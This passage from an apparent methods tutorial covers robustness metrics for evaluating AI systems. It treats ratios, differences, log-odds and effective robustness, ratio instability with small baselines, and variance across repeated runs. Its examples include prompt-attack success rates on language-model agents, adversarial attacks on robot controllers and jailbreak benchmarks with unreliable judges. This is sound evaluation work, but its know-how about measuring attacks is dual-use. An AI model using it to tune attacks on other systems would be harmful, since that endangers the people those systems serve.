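You can check for this in a table of four numbers by seeing whether one span contains the other. The third program's night scores span 80% to 96%, which contains the whole daytime range of 90% to 95%. Any rescaling that preserves order keeps the shorter span inside the longer one, so the night drop remains larger. If neither span contains the other, some rescaling will reverse the comparison.

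The original program fails this check because its spans of 80–92% and 90–95% overlap but neither contains the other. A change of scale could in principle remove its amplification, but the step from 92% to 95% would have to be at least as large on that scale as the step from 80% to 90%. On the log-odds scale, the first step is only about 0.6 times as large as the second. All five measures in the table agree that night is worse for this program, so an evaluator could reasonably report the finding and say that it holds on the usual scales.

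In the ASPI table, no model's range from execution rate to clarification rate contains another's, so the ranking of any two of the four models depends on the scale. Restricting each model to the scenarios in which it asked for clarification removes this dependence for one pair, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their execution rates become about 2.7% and 2.4%, so Flash's range (2.4–35.7%) contains o3's (2.7–34.0%) and Flash is worse affected on any scale. That conclusion depends on the 0.3-point gap between their execution rates, which is one or two attacks.

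A perturbation that lowers performance in one condition and raises it in the other also produces a crossover. VanderWeele and Knol describe a breast cancer trial in which young patients with low progesterone receptor levels did better without the drug tamoxifen, while all other groups did better with it. Changing the scale would not remove this reversal.

How much the choice of measure matters depends on the claim. Loftus assumed that a response probability is interesting only for what it reveals about something unobserved, such as memory. VanderWeele and Knol are concerned with numbers of patients, which matter in themselves. Evaluators make both kinds of claim. "Noise adds 70 more errors per 1,000 signs at night than by day" is a claim about counts, which don't need rescaling. "Darkness makes the network's internal features more fragile" is a claim about an unobserved property whose relation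 to accuracy is unknown, and a crossover is much better evidence for it than an interaction that rescaling could remove.

### Floors and ceilings

Rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and these limits constrain each measure differently. Kimi K2.5 had an attack success rate of 11.1% in the reference condition. Even if every attack during clarification had succeeded, its ratio would have been 100 / 11.1, or 9.0, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 22.1. Kimi's reference rate therefore partly determined the ranking by ratio.

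Performance drops have the opposite limit. Suppose a credit model has an AUROC of 0.90 in calm markets and 0.60 in stressed ones, and a corruption makes its inputs useless in both. The AUROC falls to 0.50, which is chance, so the drops are 0.40 and 0.10 and the amplification ratio is 0.25. The ratio is low because the AUROC in stressed markets had little room to fall, but someone who looked only at the ratio might conclude that stress protects the model.

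The choice of scale matters even when no values are extreme. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floor and ceiling effects as one visible case of a wider problem, which they illustrate with response times. In a standard model of quick decisions, people gather evidence at some rate until they have enough to answer. A slowdown from 300 to 350 milliseconds corresponds to a much larger change in that rate than a slowdown from 600 to 650, although neither pair of times is near a limit.

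### Dividing by clean performance

Evaluators often handle unequal starting points with the relative drop, which divides each drop by the clean performance in the same condition. The result is the share of its clean performance that a system loses. However, this division partly brings back the gap in clean accuracy that evaluators removed by subtracting. The weaker night program, for example, lost 5 points in both conditions, but its relative drop was 5.3% by day and 7.1% at night, only because it was already worse at reading signs in the dark.

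Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so evaluators who want a relative drop in AUROC should divide the fall by the clean score minus 0.5, rather than by the clean score itself. A fall from 0.60 to 0.55 is 8% of the clean score but half of the model's advantage over guessing.

Some researchers use errors instead of accuracy and divide the error under the perturbation by the clean error. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict air quality, wind power, the state of an electricity transformer and road traffic from sensor readings. Its benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, simulates eight faults, such as noise, drift, a stuck sensor or missing data, and leaves the true future values unchanged. For each model, it reports the mean squared error on clean data, the error under the fault that increases it most, and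 the ratio of the worst-fault error to the clean error, called degradation. A degradation of 2 means the worst fault doubles the error.

On the transformer data, a different model came first on each of the three measures. GRU, a recurrent network, had the lowest degradation. PatchTST, a transformer network, had the lowest clean error, and DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, had the lowest error under faults. On the traffic data, PatchTST had the lowest clean error but the second-highest degradation. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain these disagreements, because the same models led on each measure when Windmann and colleagues repeated the work with two more seeds.

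Low degradation can also indicate a poor model. On the traffic data, a forecaster that only repeats the values from 24 hours earlier had a degradation of 1.21, but its error was 1.270 on clean data and 1.537 under faults. PatchTST's clean error was 0.453, which would have to more than triple to reach 1.537. Chronos-2, a general-purpose model that receives no training on either dataset, had the second-lowest degradation on the air quality and wind power data, but on clean readings it did no better than a rule that repeats the last value.

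Conversely, a method can improve a model and still increase its degradation. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to mislead it, did this on the traffic data, where it lowered the absolute errors. Suppose clean error falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and error under faults falls from 0.75 to 0.64. Forecasts are better on average in both conditions, but degradation has risen from 1.5 to 1.6. An operator should prefer the second model. Degradation is still worth reporting, since a low error under faults may only reflect general accuracy, as in ImageNet-C, but it should not be the only basis for choosing a forecaster.

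### What each measure is good for

**The difference in drops** suits decisions about expected harm. If an agent handles 10,000 attacked requests in each condition, a difference of 52 points means 5,200 additional hijackings, and one of 23.2 points means 2,320. VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which relying on the ratio can misdirect a limited supply of a drug. The drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 versus 2.25), but 100 doses cure three more people in that group and five more in the second. To get a total, a company still has to multiply the difference by how often each condition occurs, because a vulnerability that appears only at night causes little harm if the cars rarely drive at night.

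**The ratio** suits claims about proportions, and it is most convincing when there is a reason to expect the condition to multiply the harm. For example, if an attack has to get past a filter and then fool the agent, its success rate is the product of two probabilities. If market stress doubles the chance of getting past the filter, the success rate doubles no matter how easily the agent is fooled, but the difference in success rates depends on the agent. *Annual Research Review*, an article on neurodevelopmental disorders, favors the multiplicative scale for a similar reason, which is that early risk factors create a vulnerable group on which later factors act.

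Ratios may also carry over better to new settings. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier trials). Results differed significantly between trials in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as differences, and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that tests for this variation may have less power on ratio scales. The evidence also comes from medical treatments, so it only weakly suggests that the same holds for attacks on software.

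**The log-odds**, the logarithm of the odds, suit rates near 0% or 100%. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 98% doubles the errors, whereas a fall from 60% to 59% barely changes them. In log-odds, the first fall is about 17 times as large as the second. To compare two conditions, evaluators calculate the log-odds without the perturbation minus the log-odds with it for each condition, then subtract the reference condition's difference from the comparison condition's. This gives the logarithm of the ratio of odds ratios (the last row in the table of sign readers).

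Readers tend to mistake odds ratios for ratios of rates, but the two are close only when the outcome is rare in both conditions. For example, Kimi's odds ratio is 13.7, but attacks on it succeeded only 5.7 times as often during clarification. Like the plain ratio, the odds ratio also has no finite value if the attack never succeeds in the reference condition.

### Effective robustness

None of these measures gives the drop to expect from a system with a given clean accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposes one that does. The paper begins with two hypothetical classifiers tested on ordinary pictures and on pictures collected differently. One falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly better on the new pictures, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5, and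 Taori and colleagues wanted to call the first more robust.

They tested 204 image classifiers and found that accuracy on the ordinary test predicted accuracy on the new pictures very well. To obtain the prediction, they converted both accuracies to log-odds and fitted a straight line through the 78 standard models, those without any special robustness training. If β(x) is the accuracy on the new pictures that this line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x, then:

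effective robustness = actual accuracy on the new pictures − β(ordinary accuracy)

A model on the line scores 0. Most techniques meant to increase robustness left models close to the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

A positive score doesn't guarantee a better model. On one set of video frames, classifiers with adversarial training had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but for one common network the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. The adversarially trained models started from a lower ordinary accuracy and lost less under the shift than that accuracy predicted. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the accuracy under the shift with the intervention minus the accuracy without it, and consider an intervention useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

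Evaluators can adapt effective robustness to two operating conditions by fitting one line for each. Suppose that sign readers with 95% clean accuracy by day typically score 91% under noise, and those with 92% at night typically score 76%. The original program scored 90% by day and 80% at night under noise. Its effective robustness is −1 point by day and +4 points at night, even though its amplification ratio is 2.4. Noise does more damage at night to all such programs, but this one loses less accuracy then than its competitors do. That would matter to someone choosing a supplier, but a passenger would still be exposed to the program's higher error rate at night.

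The result depends on which models define the line. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, proved for a class of linear models that performance on the old data determines performance on the new, under certain assumptions about how the data change. They also found that different classes of models follow different curves, so a model may sit above a line only because it belongs to another class. The test set also matters. One of the sets in Taori and colleagues' study contained only pictures that a particular network had misclassified, and the trend bent sharply at that network's accuracy. With only one or two systems to test, there is no line to fit, so effective robustness cannot be calculated.

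### A rule for choosing in advance

Before running the tests, evaluators should write down the sentence they hope to be able to publish, including its unit, and let that sentence determine the measure:

- If it is about how many more failures, losses or hijackings the condition causes, use the difference in drops.
- If it says that the condition multiplies the damage, use the ratio, and state why the effect should be proportional. The baseline drop also has to be large enough to divide by.
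- If it is about a system's susceptibility and the rates are likely to be near 0% or 100%, use log-odds.
- If it is about whether a system does better than its clean accuracy predicts, use effective robustness, and name the reference models beforehand.

The same plan should specify the score, the outcome to be counted (successes or failures) and a second measure on another scale. VanderWeele and Knol recommend presenting both additive and multiplicative results in almost every case, but few researchers do. They cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% had examined an interaction, but only one study reported it on the additive scale.

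Evaluators should publish all four original rates so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. If the planned measure and the second one lead to different conclusions, evaluators should keep the planned one as the main result and say that the conclusion depends on the scale. For example, a team that had planned to count additional hijackings would report Kimi K2.5 as the worst affected of the four agents, and would not switch to ratios because 22.1 is a more striking figure.

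## Why the ratio is unstable when the baseline drop is small

The original sign reader loses 50 of 1,000 signs to noise by day and 120 at night. A second program has the same amplification ratio of 2.4 but loses only 5 and 12. If a new set of daytime photographs is slightly easier and each program loses two fewer signs, the first program's ratio rises to 2.5, while the second's rises to 4.

### Dividing by a noisy number

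If the second program's night loss stays at 12 signs, its ratio depends on the daytime loss as follows:

| Signs lost by day | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 |
| 0 | undefined |
| −1 | −12.0 |

If noise only turns right answers into wrong ones, a count of 5 has a standard error of about 2.2 signs, so counts of 3 and 7 are ordinary, and a count of 0 or 1 comes up about once in 25 tests. If noise also turns some wrong answers right, the count varies more and can fall below zero.

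An error in the numerator matters much less. Two more or two fewer signs at night move the ratio to 2.8 or 2.0, a change of 0.4 either way. Two fewer signs by day raise it by 1.6, while two more lower it by only 0.7. The distribution of the ratio is therefore skewed, with a long tail of high values.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for experimental psychologists, explains the change of sign with a graph. With the baseline drop on the horizontal axis and the comparison drop on the vertical axis, the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the data point. When the point is close to the vertical axis, a small change in the baseline drop can move it to the other side, and the slope jumps from a large positive number to a large negative one, so almost the same data can give ratios of 12 and −12.

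The tail can be so long that the ratio has no mean. The ratio exceeds a large number t only when the estimated baseline drop lies between zero and the comparison drop divided by t. Doubling t halves that interval, which roughly halves the probability. Ratios between 200 and 400 are therefore about half as likely as ratios between 100 and 200, but twice as large, so both ranges contribute about equally to the mean. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the sum of their contributions grows without limit. As Franz notes, neither the mean nor the variance of a ratio exists if its denominator is normally distributed.

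The ratio is least stable when the perturbation does no harm in either condition, because evaluators are then dividing one random error by another. If the two errors are independent and normal, the ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal curve with much heavier tails. With equal standard errors, about 30% of such ratios lie above 2 or below −2, and about 6% lie above 10 or below −10. Averaging doesn't help, because the mean of 1,000 Cauchy values is as widely scattered as a single value.

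Most ratios are more stable than one whose denominator is a small baseline drop. According to earlier results summarized in *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (2018), the distribution of a ratio can have two peaks or look almost normal, depending mainly on the denominator's coefficient of variation. For an estimated baseline drop, this coefficient is the standard error divided by the drop. *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (2024) finds that a normal approximation suits real data on Hake's ratio, which divides the gain a class made by the gain it could have made. The ratio's mean doesn't exist in theory, but when the denominator is many standard errors from zero, denominator values near zero are too rare to matter.

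### The approximate error and the upward bias

Let c and b be the true comparison and baseline drops, and let the estimates be C = c(1 + u) and B = b(1 + v), so that u and v are the errors as shares of the true values. Then:

C / B = (c / b) × (1 + u) / (1 + v)

For small v, 1 / (1 + v) equals 1 − v + v² − …, and keeping only the first-order terms gives:

C / B ≈ (c / b) × (1 + u − v)

The relative error of the ratio is thus about u − v. If the two estimates are independent, their variances add. With s_C and s_B as the standard errors of the drops:

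relative standard error of the ratio ≈ √[(s_C / c)² + (s_B / b)²]

If noise only turns right answers into wrong ones, the first sign reader's drops of 5 and 12 points have standard errors of about 0.7 and 1.0 points, or 14% and 9% of the drops. The formula gives a relative standard error of 16% for the ratio, so the ratio is 2.4 with a standard error of about 0.4. The baseline drop accounts for nearly three quarters of the ratio's variance, even though its error is smaller in points. For the second program, the formula gives a relative standard error of 53%, so the ratio is 2.4 with a standard error of 1.3.

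The error is smaller when the two drops are positively correlated, as they usually are in a paired design. Franz's version of the formula subtracts twice the covariance of the drops, divided by c × b, under the square root.

The v² term, which the approximation leaves out, produces a bias. If the estimates are independent, the mean of C / B is c times the mean of 1 / B. The curve 1 / x bends upwards for positive x, and for such a curve the mean of the function is larger than the function of the mean. This is Jensen's inequality. If the second sign reader loses 3 signs by day in half of all tests and 7 in the other half, its mean loss is 5, but the mean of 12 / 3 and 12 / 7 is 2.86 instead of 2.4. In general:

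mean of C / B ≈ (c / b) × [1 + (s_B / b)²]

On average, the ratio is about 4% too high when the baseline drop is five standard errors from zero and 11% too high when it is three. If the estimates are normally distributed, these averages have to exclude estimated baseline drops close to zero. Statisticians have proposed corrections, but Franz reports that in practice they hardly improve on the plain ratio.

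Both formulas fail when the baseline drop is close to zero. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2019) reports simulations in which intervals based on the first-order approximation sometimes needed more than 100,000 observations before they covered the true ratio about as often as they should. Franz advises using that approximation only when the standard error is less than a third of the denominator. A Fieller interval, described later, does not need this condition.

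### Two identical conditions

How often would an evaluator report that a condition doubles a system's vulnerability when it has no effect at all? Suppose the true drop is δ points in both conditions, and the two estimates are independent and normal, each with a standard error of 1 point. The true ratio is 1. The estimated ratio exceeds 2 in either of two cases:

P(C / B > 2) = P(C > 2B and B > 0) + P(C < 2B and B < 0)

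C − 2B is normal with mean δ − 2δ = −δ and variance 1 + 4 = 5, so the probability that C exceeds 2B is Φ(−δ / √5), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For δ = 2 this is 18.6%. That figure includes about 2.3 percentage points in which B is negative and the ratio C/B is not above 2, so the probability that B is positive and the ratio exceeds 2 is 16.3%. The ratio also exceeds 2 when B is negative and C is below 2B, which adds only 0.02 percentage points.

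| True drop in both conditions | Φ(−δ / √5) | Chance that B is negative | Chance of a ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 18.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| 3 points | 9.0% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 5 points | 1.3% | below 0.001% | 1.3% |
| 10 points | 0.0004% | practically 0 | 0.0004% |

A second calculation confirms the figure for 2 points. It takes each possible range of the estimated baseline drop, and multiplies the chance of that range by the chance that the comparison drop is then more than twice as large:

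| Estimated baseline drop | Chance of this range | Chance of a ratio above 2 within it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 0 to 1 point | 13.6% | 74.7% | 10.16% |
| 1 to 2 points | 34.1% | 17.5% | 5.97% |
| Above 2 points | 50.0% | 0.3% | 0.17% |

The products add up to 16.3%. More than 60% of the false doublings come from the one in seven experiments where the estimated baseline drop is between 0 and 1 point.

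The chance of a false doubling depends only on the drop divided by its standard error, so it is also 16% for a drop of 0.02 in AUROC with a standard error of 0.01. Franz's limit of one third corresponds to the row for 3 points, where the chance is still 9%. A baseline drop can therefore be large enough for the error formula to work but too small for a precise ratio.

For drops of 3 points or more, Φ(−δ / √5) is accurate enough by itself. *Effect of the measurement errors on one-sided Synthetic-RZ control charts* (2026), a paper on industrial quality control, also uses an approximation that requires small coefficients of variation. Its justification is that measurements from a stable process should vary by much less than their mean. Evaluators cannot assume the same of a performance drop, because a robust system has a drop close to zero.

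Ratios between 0 and one half are as likely as ratios above 2, because the two conditions are interchangeable. An evaluator who picks the condition with the smaller observed drop as the reference will therefore find a doubling in about a third of experiments where both true drops are 2 points. The same data look much less impressive as a difference. For example, estimated drops of 2.9 and 1.3 points give a ratio of 2.2, but they differ by 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.4.

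### A fivefold ratio from eleven robot episodes

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested three vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. One, DeepThinkVLA, writes out its reasoning before acting. In simulated tasks, camera noise lowered its success rate from 93.0% to 92.7%. With the reasoning left blank, noise lowered the success rate from 92.7% to 91.2%.

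The success rate drops by 0.3 points under noise with the reasoning switched on and by 1.5 points with it off. The amplification ratio is therefore 5, which would mean that the robot is five times as vulnerable to noise without its reasoning. But each rate comes from 600 episodes, so the drops amount to only about 2 and 9 episodes. Without rounding, the ratio is 4.5, and one more failure under noise with the reasoning on would reduce it to 3. Trinh and colleagues report the 1.2-point gap between the drops instead of this ratio. They find that the gap is well within chance variation (p = 0.35) and conclude from a further test that any effect of the reasoning is smaller than 5 points in either direction.

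DeepThinkVLA's baseline drop of 0.3 points changes sign in a separate table of significance tests, which includes one more pair of results. There, the model succeeds in 93.1% of clean episodes and 93.2% of noisy ones, a drop of −0.1 points. Another model, RD-VLA, lost 74.3 points to the same noise, so the ratio of its drop to DeepThinkVLA's is 248 using the first baseline and −743 using the second.

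The ratio Trinh and colleagues report, 9.9, divides RD-VLA's drop by OpenVLA-OFT's drop of 7.5 points. They chose OpenVLA-OFT because it shares RD-VLA's underlying vision and language network. Its drop is also a much better denominator because it is about nine standard errors from zero.

### Small denominators without sampling noise

A ratio can be misleading even when its denominator is known exactly. Trinh and colleagues also divide the change in the robot's actions by the size of the perturbation that caused it, and call the result the amplification ratio. They choose the perturbation size themselves, so it has no sampling error. The table gives their results for DeepThinkVLA under an attack that changes each pixel by up to a fixed amount on a scale of 255 brightness steps:

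| Largest pixel change | Change in actions | Ratio | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.522 | 66.6 | 86.2% |
| 4/255 | 0.650 | 41.5 | 75.0% |
| 8/255 | 0.822 | 26.2 | 55.8% |
| 16/255 | 0.931 | 14.8 | 41.5% |
| 32/255 | 1.030 | 8.2 | 25.8% |

As the attack grew sixteenfold, the robot's behavior steadily worsened, but the ratio fell by seven eighths. It fell because the denominator also grew sixteenfold, while the numerator, the change in actions, only about doubled.

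Franz points out that a ratio is the slope of a straight line through the origin, so it summarizes a relationship well only if the numerator is proportional to the denominator. Here it isn't proportional, since even the smallest attack changes the actions half as much as the largest. One reason may be that the smallest attack already disrupts the written reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text differs from the clean version by 0.37 under the smallest attack and 0.43 under the largest.

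The size of such a ratio therefore depends partly on the evaluator's choices. Trinh and colleagues describe RD-VLA as amplifying perturbations about 49 times. They calculated this at an attack size of 8/255, using a stronger attack that searches for damaging pixel changes in ten steps. At 4/255, the actions changed almost as much (1.510 instead of 1.536), so the ratio would be 96. This doesn't affect their main use of the figure, which is to compare 4, 8 and 12 rounds of internal reasoning at the same attack size. Those three ratios all lay between 48.7 and 49.0.

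Comparing operating conditions at different attack sizes would be a mistake. An evaluator who tested DeepThinkVLA at 8/255 in the reference condition and 2/255 in the comparison condition could report an amplification of 2.5 (66.6 / 26.2), even though the actions changed less in the comparison condition.

### Averaging over tasks

Evaluators who test several tasks can calculate a ratio for each and average the ratios, or average the drops first and divide once. The results can differ enough to reverse a conclusion. Trinh and colleagues measured how far a one-step attack and the ten-step attack lowered the success of OpenVLA-7B, a related model, on simulated tasks. The ratios are calculated from their results:

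| Task | Drop, one-step attack | Drop, ten-step attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 5.0 points | 20 points | 4.0 |
| Move an object near another | −6.7 points | 20 points | −3.0 |
| Open a drawer | 35.0 points | 45 points | 1.3 |

The ten-step attack did more damage on every task, but the mean of the three ratios is 0.77, which would suggest it was the weaker attack. The ratio of the mean drops is 28.3 / 11.1, or 2.55. The drops of 5.0 and −6.7 points represent only 3 and 4 episodes out of 60, yet those two tasks largely determine the mean of the ratios.

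The ratio of means is also an average of the individual ratios, but it weights each one by its baseline drop:

ΣCᵢ / ΣBᵢ = Σ (Bᵢ / ΣB) × (Cᵢ / Bᵢ)

This average gives almost no weight to a task with a baseline drop near zero, however extreme its ratio. The plain mean of ratios weights all tasks equally, so the tasks with the smallest baseline drops dominate it.

More data doesn't necessarily solve this. In Franz's simulations, the mean of individual ratios was usually too high when the denominators varied moderately and too low when they varied a lot. Its confidence intervals were less reliable with 500 pairs of measurements than with 20, because they narrowed around the wrong value. Discarding the most extreme quarter of the ratios reduced the scatter but left the bias.

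When ratios are averaged, which condition looks worse also depends on which one is the reference. If one task has a ratio of 2 and another has 1/2, their mean is 1.25 whichever condition is the reference, so each condition seems 25% worse than the other. A geometric mean gives 1 both ways, but it only works if every drop is positive.

Averaging the drops before taking their ratio lets tasks with large drops dominate the result. If the claim is about a typical task, evaluators need the individual ratios, and the median of those ratios may be the best summary if every baseline drop is safely above zero. If the claim is about total harm, the ratio of means is the right choice.

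Both methods still require checking the signs of the drops. Trinh and colleagues left out a fourth task, picking up a can, because the model completed it only 10% of the time without an attack. The two attacks raised the success rate by 28 and 33 percentage points. Dividing −33 by −28 gives a ratio of 1.2, which looks ordinary even though both attacks helped the robot.

### Atari games and weak-to-strong training

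Researchers who train programs to play Atari video games have a similar problem with denominators. Points in different games aren't comparable, so they convert them into human-normalized scores, defined in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) along these lines:

human-normalized score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

An earlier method, dividing by the score of random play alone, was worse. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the games as a test for AI, considered this method, but random play scores close to zero in *Freeway*, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 points became thousands. Dividing by the gap between human and random play fixes *Freeway*, where the gap is almost 30 points, but not every game. In the reference scores listed in *Atari-5* (2022), the human average in *Double Dunk* is −16.4 and random play scores −18.55, a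 gap of 2.15 points. A program that scores +20 therefore gets a normalized score of 17.9, or 1,790% of human performance. In *Asteroids*, where the gap is 46,670 points, a program would need about 840,000 points to get the same normalized score.

In an average over the standard 57 games, that one *Double Dunk* result adds 31 percentage points. If the human average had been one point higher, the result would add only 21. Repeating the program's runs doesn't reveal this problem, because researchers use the same reference scores each time. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still takes its reference scores from earlier work by Mnih and colleagues.

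Many researchers therefore cap each score at the human level or report the median score across games. Capping hides all differences above human level. The median ignores how well or badly a program does in most games, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* warns that researchers can raise the median by tuning for games near the middle.

Weak-to-strong generalization provides a case in which the denominator can be negative. Researchers train a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one, and measure how much of the gap between them the training closes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues, proposed the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives as:

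PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weaker model's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the strong model's performance when trained on the weaker model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model trained on the weaker model's labels does no better than the weaker model, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

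*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used Mistral-7B as the weaker model and Llama3-8B as the stronger one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 11.6% and 12.6% with correct labels, so each percentage point the strong model gains from weak-to-strong training raises the PGR by 1, the full difference between no recovery and full recovery. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the supposedly weaker model scored 89.4% with correct labels and the stronger one 89.1%. A strong model that reached 90% after weak-to-strong training would beat both scores but have a PGR of −2. The paper treats PGR as invalid in such cases and reports accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) also uses accuracy in its main text, because the variation in PGR between different weak models was not informative.

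### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to add a constant to the denominator, but this biases the ratio. If both drops are 2 points, adding 1 to the baseline drop alone gives 2 / 3 instead of 1, which makes the comparison condition look safer. Adding the constant to both drops avoids this. In the identical-conditions example, adding 1 point to both raises the true drops from 2 to 3 and lowers the chance of a false doubling from 16% to 9%. Adding 3 points lowers it to 1.3%.

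But adding a constant to both drops also shrinks real effects. Drops of 4 and 2 points have a ratio of 2, which becomes 1.67 with a constant of 1 and 1.4 with a constant of 3. If C is the larger drop, B is the baseline drop and k is the constant, the ratio exceeds 1 by (C − B) / (B + k). When k is much larger than B, this is approximately the difference in drops divided by k, so the evaluators might as well report the difference, which doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice.

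Another option is to report a ratio only if the baseline drop reaches some minimum. This works badly if evaluators apply the minimum to the same estimate they divide by. Suppose both true drops are 2 points and evaluators require an estimated baseline drop of at least 2. Half of the experiments pass, and false doublings almost disappear. But the passing experiments overestimate the baseline drop by 0.8 points on average. Three quarters of the reported ratios are therefore below 1, and readers would wrongly conclude that the comparison condition protects the system.

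Evaluators can avoid this bias by using a separate pilot test to decide whether the baseline drop is large enough, and then calculating the ratio from new data only. Judging by the table for identical conditions, the true drop should be at least about five standard errors. This rule still excludes systems that are very robust in the reference condition, which may include the most important cases. A sign reader that loses nothing by day and 20 points at night has no usable ratio, but its difference in drops is 20 points.

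A stronger perturbation increases the baseline drop, but the ratio then describes that perturbation, which may be less realistic. Performance in the comparison condition may also already be at its floor. RD-VLA's ratio to OpenVLA-OFT was 9.9 under camera noise. Under the ten-step attack, it was 1.46 at 4/255 and 1.14 at 8/255. The attack and the noise are different perturbations, but the decline between the two attack sizes comes entirely from the floor. RD-VLA's success was zero at both sizes, so its drop could not grow, while OpenVLA-OFT's drop rose from 61.3 points to 78.3. Evaluators should therefore choose a strength at which performance in both conditions is well away from its limits, and also report the ratio at weaker and stronger settings.

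A larger test set reduces the error while still measuring the same quantity. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, so turning a baseline drop of two standard errors into one of five takes 6.25 times as many items, or 6,250 photographs instead of 1,000. Collecting that much data may be cheap for a sign reader, but it is expensive for a robot and impossible for a lender whose records contain only one crisis. The difference in drops needs no minimum baseline drop. In the identical-conditions example, its standard error is 1.4 points whether the true drops are 2 points or 10.

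## Repeating runs: what to vary and how often

A larger test set reduces only the error that comes from the choice of test items. If chance in training made a sign-reading network unusually fragile, testing it on 100,000 photographs would measure its fragility very precisely. But the evaluators would have to train another network in the same way to find out how fragile that one would be.

### Six sources of variation

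*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) traces noise in safety tests of language models to the dataset, the automated search for attacks, the sampled responses and the judge. Evaluators who train their own models also get noise from the training seed and from how the data is split.

| Source | What changes by chance | Repetition that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
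| Test items | How hard the chosen items are | Test on new items, or resample the existing ones |
| Training seed | Starting values and order of the training examples | Retrain with other seeds |
| Data split | Which cases go into training and which into testing | Divide the data again and retrain |
| Attack initialization | Where the search for a damaging change begins | Rerun the attack on the same model and items |
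| Sampled outputs | The words a language model happens to pick | Collect several responses to each item |
| Automated judge | The verdict on a given response | Submit the same response again, and to other judges |

Resampling the existing items means drawing a new test set from them at random, with some items repeated and others left out, and recalculating the score. It needs no new data or runs.

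Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of randomness in training affected scores. On five tasks, they changed each source's seed 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data produced the most variance, apparently because the test sets were small. Changing the network's initial weights generally produced less than half as much. Evaluators who vary only the initial weights can therefore miss the largest source of variance.

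Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that attack success rates mostly varied by up to 20 points across five attack seeds. They used only ten prompts, however, so one changed outcome shifts the rate by 10 points. Evaluators who want to measure this variation should record the result for every seed. Keeping only the most damaging result, as with the restarts described earlier, gives a stronger attack but no measure of its variation.

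Automated judges can change their verdict on an unchanged response. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated identical calls to four judges at temperature zero, and the variation in verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reached about 40% when the decision was close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated verdicts from the same judge matched 86% of the time at temperature 1, but verdicts from different judges matched only 76% of the time. Repeated calls to one judge would miss the disagreement between judges.

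Repeated runs would also miss an error that the judge makes every time, which only human labels can reveal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check judges' verdicts on attacked outputs and found that the judges did no better on average than a coin flip. The judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, passed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of non-violating ones. By the formula for measured rates given earlier, true violation rates of 5% and 10% would come out as about 40% and 42%, so a true ratio of 2 would shrink to 1.06 however often the evaluators repeated the test.

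### What a fixed seed does

If an evaluator runs the same program ten times with seed 42, the standard deviation of the drops should be zero, but only because all ten runs repeat one random draw. Evaluators who use several seeds and publish them can measure the variation and still let others reproduce each run.

Fixing the random choices may not make a large model's results reproducible. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely next word.

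Training can diverge in the same way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice repeated the pretraining of a small language model with its original seed. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text. The starting values and data order were identical, but graphics processors can round the same calculation slightly differently each time, and the hardware and software also differed from those of the original run.

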